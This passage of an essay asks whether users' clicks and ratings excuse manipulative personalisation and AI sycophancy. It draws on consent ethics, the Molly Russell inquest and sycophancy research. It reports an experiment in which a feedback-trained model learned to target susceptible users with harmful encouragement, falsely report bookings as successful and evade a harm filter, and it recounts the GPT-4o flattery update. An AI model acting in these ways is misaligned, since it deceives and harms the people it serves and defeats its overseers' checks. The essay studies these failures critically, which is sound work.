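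Solove takes a middle position, in which weak consent gives a company only a weak licence, along with duties to obtain the consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. He would not abolish consent, because some people do want to trade their data for discounts and abolition would override their choice. Solove limits the argument to privacy, but it also suits personalised influence, since the same click often supplies both the data and the supposed permission. On this view, Nora's acceptance of the terms might allow the company to learn from her ratings, but it would not excuse using them in ways that work against her.

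### When an adult asks for flattery

An explicit request is far stronger evidence of consent, and it is the hardest case for critics of the defence. A woman halfway through her first novel tells an assistant to say only good things about it for the next month. She has read about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people and praise them more than the facts warrant. She knows the praise will be useless as criticism, but she wants it because criticism makes her stop writing. Another user, preparing to ask for a raise, wants to hear only the arguments on his side. A third spends an evening in romantic role play with a character he knows is software.

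These users are competent and informed, they can stop whenever they like, and nobody is deceiving them. Praise that a person has asked for misleads her no more than an actor's declaration of love misleads the audience. People have always asked friends for this kind of support, and refusing it to the novelist would mean claiming to know better than she does how to get her book written. The defence succeeds here because she said what she wanted, so nobody has to infer it from her clicks.

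A more extreme version of the novelist's request is a patient asking a doctor to lie if the outlook is hopeless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves that case open, but describes it as relatively easy to accept that a patient can give up the right to full disclosure if she can reclaim it by asking. The novelist's arrangement meets this condition as long as the assistant answers her honestly when she asks it to.

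Three weeks later, she asks whether the book is ready to send to an agent. Her instruction still applies if taken literally, but she now means to act on the answer. On Millum and Bromwich's account, her request covers only what both sides understood it to cover, and probably neither had this question in mind. The assistant can ask whether she wants encouragement or an honest opinion. Her request also doesn't permit the assistant to tell her what she wants to hear about a lump in her neck, or the company to make the model more flattering to everyone.

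A month of praise may also have effects that she could not have foreseen. Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of a drug trial. In one, the doctor tells a patient about the risks she knows of and warns that there may be others. His consent is valid even if an unknown risk turns out to be real. In the other, the doctor doesn't mention a further risk she knows of, and his consent is invalid because she has used what she knows to control his decision. A company can therefore rely on a user's consent to unforeseen effects only while it doesn't know about them either. If its own research showed that people who asked for months of one-sided encouragement tended to spend their savings on hopeless projects, it would have to tell users before relying on their requests.

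Some duties may hold whatever the user has asked for, as Schaber's argument allows. If the novelist says she has stopped taking her insulin because it interrupts her writing, the assistant should not congratulate her, even though she asked for encouragement.

### When an earlier request says the opposite

A request for praise lapses when it has served its purpose or when the user withdraws it. A conflict between an earlier instruction and a later one is harder to resolve. Suppose the novelist had written in January, "Never flatter me about my writing, even if I beg you to," and then begged for flattery in March after a rejection.

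In January the novelist told the company how to treat exactly this plea. If the company gives in at once, it cannot say that it only followed her wishes, because she expressed two conflicting wishes and the company chose between them. But in March she is still a competent adult, and people are allowed to change their minds. In medicine, an advance directive mainly guides the care of patients who can no longer decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to sign away the right to withdraw consent to a bodily intrusion. Holding the novelist to her rule is much milder than continuing such an intrusion after she objects, since the assistant only declines to flatter her and she can easily find another that will.

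A delay would respect both instructions. Allcott and colleagues gave some phone users limits that they could extend only after a short wait, and a company could let the novelist cancel her rule starting the next morning. If she still wants flattery then, the assistant should provide it. The assistant should also take account of new facts. If Nora reports that her brother has hit her, it should stop encouraging her to make peace with him, even if she once told it always to do so.

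### When manipulation or youth weakens consent

Trickery can void consent by leaving a person without the crucial facts, and pressure can void it by making the choice less than free. But a judge must also ask whether the manipulation worked. Millum and Bromwich consider a doctor who hides a risk that her patient has already learned about elsewhere. She has treated him disrespectfully but has not controlled his decision, so his consent stands.

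Consent can also fail when the person seeking it created the need for it. Hyams finds it plausible that if someone pushes you down a hole and then asks for a million pounds to lower a rope, your agreement to pay has no force. An app that talked a user out of seeing her friends, and then charged her for companionship in the evenings, would be in much the same position.

Children's consent counts for less because they are worse at foreseeing a choice's consequences, and how much less depends on the stakes. In Hyams's example, a little girl can buy a chocolate mouse, but she may need her parents' agreement to have surgery. Likewise, a ten-year-old can choose a cartoon by tapping on it, but his taps cannot authorise a company to work out what will keep him watching and use that to keep him there. A parent can give permission for an account, but few parents know what a chatbot will later say to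 their child, which is one argument for age rules on companion apps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's refusal of a bodily intervention often counts even when that patient could not give valid consent. By the same reasoning, a company should stop when a child asks it to, even though it cannot treat the same child's request for more as valid consent.

### What Nora agreed to

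Nora was competent, as far as anyone knows, and nobody forced her to use the assistant. But she agreed to hear its opinion, not to be told whatever she wanted to hear. Its agreement could reassure her only if she believed it might have disagreed. The novelist knew she was getting praise because she had requested it, but Nora had no such arrangement. The company might reply that Nora made her wishes obvious by rewording the question until she liked the answer. That shows she hoped for agreement, but she could still have wanted an honest opinion, just as patients who hope for good news still want their real test results.

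If the company had told her plainly that the assistant would side with her more often as she rated its replies, and she had carried on, she would have accepted that risk and her complaint would be much weaker. Without that warning, she accepted only the risk anyone takes in asking for advice, that the advice may be wrong.

The company may honestly have believed that she consented. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer in which a man asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower. She mishears, thinks he wants the lawn mower, and says yes. He does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to keep it for good, she could fairly ask for it back once the mistake was discovered. An honest mistake might therefore excuse what the company did before it understood the problem, but the company would still have to undo what it could. It could erase the ratings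 from the assistant's memory and leave them out of future training, though neither step would bring back the calls from her brother that she did not answer.

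## When the signal comes from a vulnerable person

Nora was competent as far as anyone knew, but nobody knew whether she was well. If she was depressed during those two months, or had no one else to talk to in the evenings, the company could still truthfully say that she gave every rating herself. But her ratings might then be weaker evidence of what would help her, and the company might owe her more than the film service owes the horror fan.

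### What people owe to those who depend on them

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that most of what people owe one another doesn't come from agreements. He held that we are also responsible for people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our choices, even if we have promised them nothing. Parents, for example, owe their children care because neglect would harm them. On this view, a company's duties to its users extend beyond the terms both sides accept.

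Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, explain Goodin's principle using two people, Mary and Sally. The more Sally's actions can affect Mary's interests, the greater Sally's responsibility to protect them. Mary is at particular risk of exploitation when Sally controls something that Mary needs and cannot get elsewhere.

Goodin also held that Sally's duty depends on what she can do to help, not on how Mary became vulnerable, even if Mary brought the trouble on herself. If he is right, a company can't excuse itself by showing that a user was unhappy before she opened the app. Rogers and colleagues think he goes too far, and side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argued that the history affects who should respond and how. Their view seems better, but it still doesn't permit a company to make an unhappy user worse. It also implies that a company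 that helped cause her unhappiness has a duty to repair the harm it did.

Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, feelings and a need for other people, and it varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A family whose house has flooded is vulnerable for a few weeks if it has insurance and a helpful government, and perhaps for good if it has neither. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions or attempts to help that backfire. For example, a man with a cognitive disability needs carers, who may abuse him.

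Pathogenic vulnerability is the most damaging kind for the revealed-interest defence, because the company may have produced it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that a provider partly creates the user's vulnerability when it designs an artificial companion to become steadily more intimate. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) adds that a human-like system can leave a person in a more dangerous state than the one it was meant to relieve. For example, a lonely man might start using a chatbot for company and then stop ringing his friends.

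Some legal scholars go further and say that digital products can make anyone vulnerable. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, describe "digital vulnerability" as a universal state of defencelessness against sellers who hold data about their customers and design the places where those customers shop. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, in *Vulnerable by Design*, make a similar case about recommender systems. They point out that laws tend to protect listed groups, such as children and people with disabilities. Dieting videos may be harmless to most viewers but still hurt someone with an eating disorder, and the definitions they reviewed do not explicitly include people with eating disorders.

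According to Transformative Private Law, a legal website, some scholars want the law to presume that every consumer is vulnerable online. Rogers and colleagues had already warned against applying the label so broadly in medical research, where it had come to cover nearly everyone. If everyone is vulnerable, people can no longer use the label to decide whom to help first.

Rogers and colleagues distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is present. Everyone would suffer without food, but only some people are hungry now. Digital vulnerability is mostly dispositional, since almost anyone could find it hard to stop scrolling an endless feed. That is a good reason for general rules about design, but a judge deciding a particular case also needs to know whether the person was already in trouble and whether the product made it worse.

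### A real signal can be a symptom

A man with untreated diabetes is thirsty all day. Each bottle of cola he buys relieves his thirst for a while, but raises his blood sugar and leaves him thirstier than before. A shopkeeper who restocks according to his purchases will follow his demand exactly by ordering more and more cola.

A signal that a user gives online can be a symptom, meaning that the person's condition causes them to give it. Responding to a symptom is often harmless, as when someone with flu asks for soup. It does harm when satisfying the signal also worsens or prolongs the condition. The condition then produces more signals, and by following those too, the system worsens or prolongs it further. In *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022), the computer scientists Milton and Chancellor proposed that recommendations could worsen symptoms in this way among people recovering from mental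 illness or relapsing.

The strength of the system's response can decide whether the person gets better. Suppose a girl's low mood would fade by 20 per cent a week if she never opened the app. The app shows her gloomy posts in proportion to how low she feels, and the posts lower her mood further. If they add back 10 per cent a week, she still recovers, and after ten weeks her low mood has shrunk to about a third of what it was:

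0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the feed responds three times as strongly and the posts add back 30 per cent, her low mood grows by 10 per cent a week and after ten weeks is more than two and a half times as bad:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

Real moods don't follow a formula this neat. But the girl's clicks could be equally sincere in both cases, and the only difference is the company's setting.

Some of the checks on the defence's first premise work poorly here. Asking people a week later is a good way to catch a passing craving, but depression can last for months and affect the later answer too. A depressed person may say calmly that bleak posts are the only honest ones. The judge may have to wait until the person recovers, or rely on people who knew them before they became depressed.

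Critics can also misuse the argument. A woman with bipolar disorder who is furious with her sister may have good reason to be, and treating whatever an ill person wants as a symptom would be insulting and often wrong. Gloomy material can also help. Many widowers have found comfort in reading about other people's grief. To treat a signal as a symptom, someone judging the case needs some evidence that the want came with the condition and that satisfying it did harm. If Nora had forgiven her brother's remarks for years and stopped forgiving them in the month she stopped sleeping, that would be evidence of the first, since irritability and withdrawal are common in depression.

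### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north London, died in November 2017. Senior coroner Andrew Walker held an inquest in September 2022 and concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, sets out the findings and much of the evidence.

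Nobody disputed that the signals were Molly Russell's own. In the last six months of her life, she used Instagram's buttons about 130 times a day on average, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*, which counts 11,000 likes, 5,000 saves and 3,500 shares. *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account from the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, reports that she liked, saved or shared 16,300 posts in that time, 2,100 of them about depression, self-harm or suicide.

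That average of 13 per cent is misleading, although a company could say that seven-eighths of what she responded to was something else. The coroner found that the platforms' algorithms sometimes produced "binge periods" of such material, and that some of it was "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". For example, Pinterest sent her an email headed "10 depression pins you might like". Some of the content discouraged talking to people who might have helped, and the coroner found that the sites normalised her condition "without any counterbalance of normality".

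Her Pinterest account shows how much a count of signals can leave out. She saved 155 items to a board called Stay Strong, which was mostly positive, and 469 to a much bleaker one called Nothing to Worry About. A system that only counted saves would rank the bleaker material three to one over the positive. A friend looking at both boards would have seen a girl trying to keep her spirits up, and might have sent her more for Stay Strong.

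Judson Hoffman, a Pinterest executive, admitted the site was "not safe" when she used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, accepted that two posts shown at the inquest broke Instagram's rules, but called the material safe overall. She said such posts were often a "cry for help", and that it was safe for people to be able to express themselves.

Lagone's argument has some force for the people who wrote the posts, who may have felt less alone for doing so, but it is a much weaker defence of recommending the posts to a depressed 14-year-old. If writing such a post can be a cry for help, so can liking, saving or sharing 2,100 of them, and recommending more is a poor response. Navin Venugopal, the child psychiatrist who gave expert evidence, said the material would have made the girl feel more hopeless.

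The coroner concluded that the material contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He did not find that she would have lived without it, and he said only that algorithms chose "some" of it, not how much. An inquest cannot hold anyone liable, but courts have since considered liability in other cases, including one that ended in a 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube. Still, the finding shows clearly enough that a person's signals can be genuine and plentiful without being a guide to what that person should get.

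The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) records that Walker sent a report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter the following month. Wilkins's *UK Coroner orders major online platform to provide to his court* (2022) lists Walker's six concerns. One was the use of algorithms to supply content together with adverts. The others were about age checks, the lack of separate services or content for children, and parents' inability to see what their children were viewing. After Molly's death, her family kept receiving emails that promoted depressing content.

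### What Instagram showed unhappy teenagers

A single death, however well documented, cannot show how common the pattern is. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal Meta study that looked at a larger group. During the 2023–24 school year Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and how often. Its researchers then went through samples of what each had seen over three months, sorting the posts by hand. The Deccan Chronicle printed the story in full, with these figures:

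| Share of what they saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Content close to eating-disorder material | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All content about mature themes, risk, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The first row covers posts that focus on certain body parts, judge body types or deal with disordered eating. Instagram's rules did not ban these posts, though Meta's own advisers had urged the company to show teenagers fewer of them.

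The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for the posts. Another difficulty is that they grouped people by how they said they felt after using Instagram, so anyone the posts upset was more likely to be in the first column.

If girls who dislike their bodies seek out pictures that make them dislike their bodies more, a feed that gives them three times as much is responding to a symptom, like the diabetic's thirst. So even if these teenagers were looking for the posts, as a defender would prefer to think, that clears the company only if the posts did no harm. The study found an association and included experts' concerns, but it did not prove that the posts caused harm. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025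 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers.

### Audits with test accounts

Investigators can partly separate the system's influence from the user's by opening test accounts, which have no history and don't reflect anyone's mood. If a test account follows a few dieting pages and its recommendations fill up with pictures of dangerously thin women, the system must have supplied them in response to those first few signals, since no unhappy teenager was looking for them.

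*Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project with the campaign group Reset, examined Instagram's recommendations to adult and teenage accounts. Instagram recommended accounts full of disturbing images to users who had shown an interest in getting thin, and many of the recommended accounts openly promoted anorexia and bulimia. Wanting to lose weight is common, but Instagram treated it as an interest in eating disorders. That is a serious mistake with any user, and it is dangerous when the user is already at risk.

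Test accounts have the opposite weakness to Meta's survey. They show what a system will do but not how often it does so to real people, who get bored, see their friends' posts and rarely click on a single subject for hours. The investigator also chooses what to click and can deliberately seek out harmful recommendations. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews of many audits that put the share of recommendations posing a detectable risk at 8 to 10 per cent.

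Researchers have adapted the method to chatbots, where the test account has to hold a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests nine widely used chatbots with simulated users, each with a particular psychiatric vulnerability and a reason for talking. Risky replies were common. The risk usually built up over several turns rather than appearing in a single very bad reply, and it depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability and reason for talking. The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop.

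A company that tests its chatbot's safety one answer at a time could therefore pass every answer and miss the harm. The researchers also warn that an obvious remedy, making the chatbot more empathetic, may encourage people to depend on it emotionally.

### A model that learned whom to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained their own models, rather than auditing finished products, to see what a model would learn if its developer simply followed users' approvals.

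The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It held short conversations with simulated users, starting from 128,000 situations in four settings. Another copy of the same model played most of the users and rated the conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to produce more of the first and fewer of the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

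| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse or violence, and approves of encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
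| Political questions | Reveals an opinion by the way they ask | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme, though nobody had asked for it and the original model had mostly behaved well. In these first runs every user rewarded bad replies, whereas many real people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues accept that this setup is unrealistic for therapy conversations.

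The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. A susceptible minority still approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest approved of sound advice. The model saw a background note about each user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot and that the others made up their own minds. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. It also gave opposite responses to two users who differed only in these traits. Other differences in the notes produced the same effect, so it did not depend on describing anyone as gullible.

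A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and each user approves only of the kind of reply they like.

| What the model does | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Advises everyone properly | 980 |
| Encourages the 20 and advises the rest | 1,000 |

Giving everyone proper advice earns almost as many approvals as possible, but training also rewards the last 20, which come from giving bad advice to the users who like it. The developer could truthfully say that the model gave each user what that user approved of, but it would also have trained the model to find those users. On the exploiting-weakness account of manipulation, Nora's assistant was not manipulative because it had played on no known weakness. This model learned to look for weakness, so the verdict on that account changes.

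Williams and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training, until these made up as much as three-quarters of the data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The version trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model, since it misbehaved only with susceptible users.

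Next they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, with different instructions and degrees of strictness. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned bad habits from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about tickets. The model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter was worse at recognising this.

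The experiment's one large limitation is that the researchers wrote the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, so the results show what training can do with such approvals but don't measure how often real people give them. The models were also small, though the effect appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. A commercial developer would also combine thumbs ratings with other signals. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because doing so might have been unethical. But their argument requires only that a few real people approve of replies that harm them, and it would be surprising if none did.

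### When a company cannot tell who is vulnerable

A company may accept all of this but reply that it cannot tell which of its users are vulnerable. The model in the simulation managed to find them, which suggests that conversations sometimes contain the information. But it is easier to learn which users will reward encouragement than which are ill, and real users do not come with a background note as the simulated users did.

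The statistics are on the company's side at first sight. Suppose that 1 conversation in 300 involves someone who is severely vulnerable, a rate close to what researchers have found in real use. A company builds a detector that catches 90 per cent of these conversations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 300,000 conversations:

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false alarms = 299,000 × 0.05 = 14,950

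share of flags that are correct = 900 / (900 + 14,950) ≈ 6%

So about 94 per cent of an apparently good detector's alarms are false, because people who are not vulnerable greatly outnumber those who are. A company that froze every flagged account, or rang the user's family, would upset nearly 17 people who are not vulnerable for each vulnerable person it reached.

The detector can still be useful, because the roughly 5 per cent of conversations it flags contain 90 per cent of the people who need help. With these figures, a precaution is worth taking if the good it does a vulnerable person is more than about 17 times the harm it does someone wrongly flagged. Asking Nora how her brother might see things, on the tenth evening of the same quarrel, would easily pass this test, because at worst it would mildly annoy her if she were well.

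The company can save more burdensome steps for stronger evidence. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 750 of the false alarms, so about half of the flags that passed both checks would be right. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a man's dark jokes will probably mislead both.

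Some precautions can protect vulnerable people without detecting who they are. Oak and colleagues tested one for feeds, using a language model to compare posts two at a time and move the more harmful ones down the list for every user. It did better than two widely used moderation tools at keeping harmful items away from the top. The test used sequences of 20 items from labelled collections and had no real users. Comparing every pair in a 20-item list also takes 190 comparisons. Still, the method leaves the posts available to anyone who wants them.

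General precautions also avoid the need to detect who is vulnerable. Milton and Chancellor point out that looking for signs of mental illness in people's behaviour raises serious privacy questions. A company that keeps a list of its depressed teenage users creates a new danger for them, whatever it intended to do with the list.

Precautions can backfire in other ways too. Rogers and colleagues discuss the Australian government's 2007 emergency measures in the Northern Territory, whose stated purpose was to protect Aboriginal children from sexual abuse. In their view, the measures created new vulnerabilities, partly by treating whole communities as incapable. They recommend responses that give people back some control over their lives. A chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a telephone number whenever someone mentions sadness may leave a lonely person lonelier. Offering the number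 and continuing the conversation would take very little extra effort.

A company can truthfully say it knew nothing about a particular person, but it can seldom say so about its users as a group. Meta found its 223 unhappy teenagers by asking them. In the same study, Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5 per cent of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This did not greatly surprise the researchers, because Meta had built those tools to catch breaches of its rules and had only recently begun work on one that could detect this material.

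## How far the defence excuses sycophancy in language models

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are neither ill nor isolated, so a company could protect every vulnerable user and still mislead the rest through sycophancy. The revealed-interest defence looks strong here because users often rate agreeable answers higher.

### How approval teaches agreement

By 2023, researchers had found that language models tended to echo users' opinions, but mostly in artificial tests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. They often backed down when users questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. These models are now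 obsolete, but why they behaved this way still matters.

The researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …))

Here f₁ is 1 if reply A has more of the first feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they have the same amount, and a₁ is the weight of that feature, estimated from people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthfulness also helped predict the choice, and no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

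Even small preferences like these can be harmful. Suppose that agreement and truthfulness each give a reply a 56 per cent chance of winning, a weight of 0.24 each. When the user is right, the true reply also agrees with them, so the weights add to 0.48 and that reply wins 62 per cent of the time. When the user is wrong, one reply is true and the other agrees, so the weights cancel and the choice depends on other qualities, such as how well each reply is written. A reward model trained on these choices would score a correction no higher than an error that agrees with the user, even though the people choosing value truth as much as agreement.

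*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, complicates this account. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so the researchers graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They then measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

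| Who chose | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Real users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall the preference for agreement was weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. This counts against the idea that people simply like flattery. But real users leaned strongly towards agreement when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, as Nora would be if she had misjudged her brother. People recruited to express their values leaned slightly against it. What people seem to want therefore depends on whom a company chooses to ask and how it chooses to ask them.

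A model can also become more agreeable without any signal from users. Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grades from an automated judge whose instructions stressed qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played down those qualities. The researchers deliberately picked the qualities most likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it usually is. A company can't excuse agreement produced this way by saying that it was following its users, because the pressure came from its own instructions.

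A larger effect appeared when the researchers gave 14 finished models information about the user. A short profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when it was someone else's, while a long impersonal text slightly lowered it. So an assistant with a memory may agree more with Nora partly because its context contains personal material, regardless of what that material shows about her wishes.

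### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update of April 2025 shows how these pressures can combine in a real product. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By OpenAI's own description, the withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

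Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more detailed account on 2 May, it said it had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

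OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk for some time, and its published rules already discouraged such behaviour. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and amount of use showed that they liked it. But this trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, users' approval, so a model trained to win approval could pass even if its advice was bad.

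Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

If the revealed-interest defence were sound, OpenAI would have been wrong to withdraw the update, since users had tried it and preferred it. A defender can fairly reply that the complaints after the launch were signals too. But then OpenAI had to decide which signals to believe, and it could not decide just by following users' signals.

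OpenAI has a partial excuse for those few days, since it seems to have made an honest mistake, which it quickly reversed. The excuse is weaker than it would have been two years earlier, because researchers had since published evidence that human approval rewards agreement, and the company's own testers had noticed a problem. Any developer that now trains on thumbs ratings without checking for sycophancy would have very little excuse, because it can learn from OpenAI's published account.

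### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They first gave 11 models requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than humans did.

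That figure seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans supported the person asking in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

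The results for advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the "87 per cent support" figure does not cover all the models' replies. A Reddit forum is also an imperfect moral authority, though the researchers found similar results when they used other people's judgements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, dates the tests to between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models tested.

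The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got flattering responses with people who got critical ones.

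| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Zuckerberg asked at his trial why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Participants in these experiments had a good experience, and the harm fell partly on someone outside the conversation.

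The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral version. In the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, although nobody knew who had been at fault. The gap therefore combines the effects of too much support and too much blame, and some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point because outsiders had already judged them. All three experiments measured what people intended immediately afterwards, not whether they later contacted the other person.

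### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often such risks arise in everyday use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for the risk that a user would come to believe something false or leave a moral judgement or personal decision to Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify and summarise the conversations.

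Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Claude seldom invented facts in the risky conversations. More often it validated what the user already believed, most commonly about what was going on in someone else's mind.

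The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had written, gave ratings well below average.

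Some of this split was bound to appear, because the researchers recognised harmful actions partly by remarks such as "it wasn't me", and false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People who make the first kind of remark are unlikely to be pleased with the conversation, while people who make the second usually are. The ratings also can't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer. But the split shows why approval is poor evidence of good advice: someone who has been misled may feel as satisfied as someone who has learned something true, and may give the same rating.

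Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 prompts designed to invite overreach. Choosing the reply it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. So a developer can do better than rewarding raw approval, though this preference model did not reliably discourage disempowering replies.

### How a careful reasoner can go wrong

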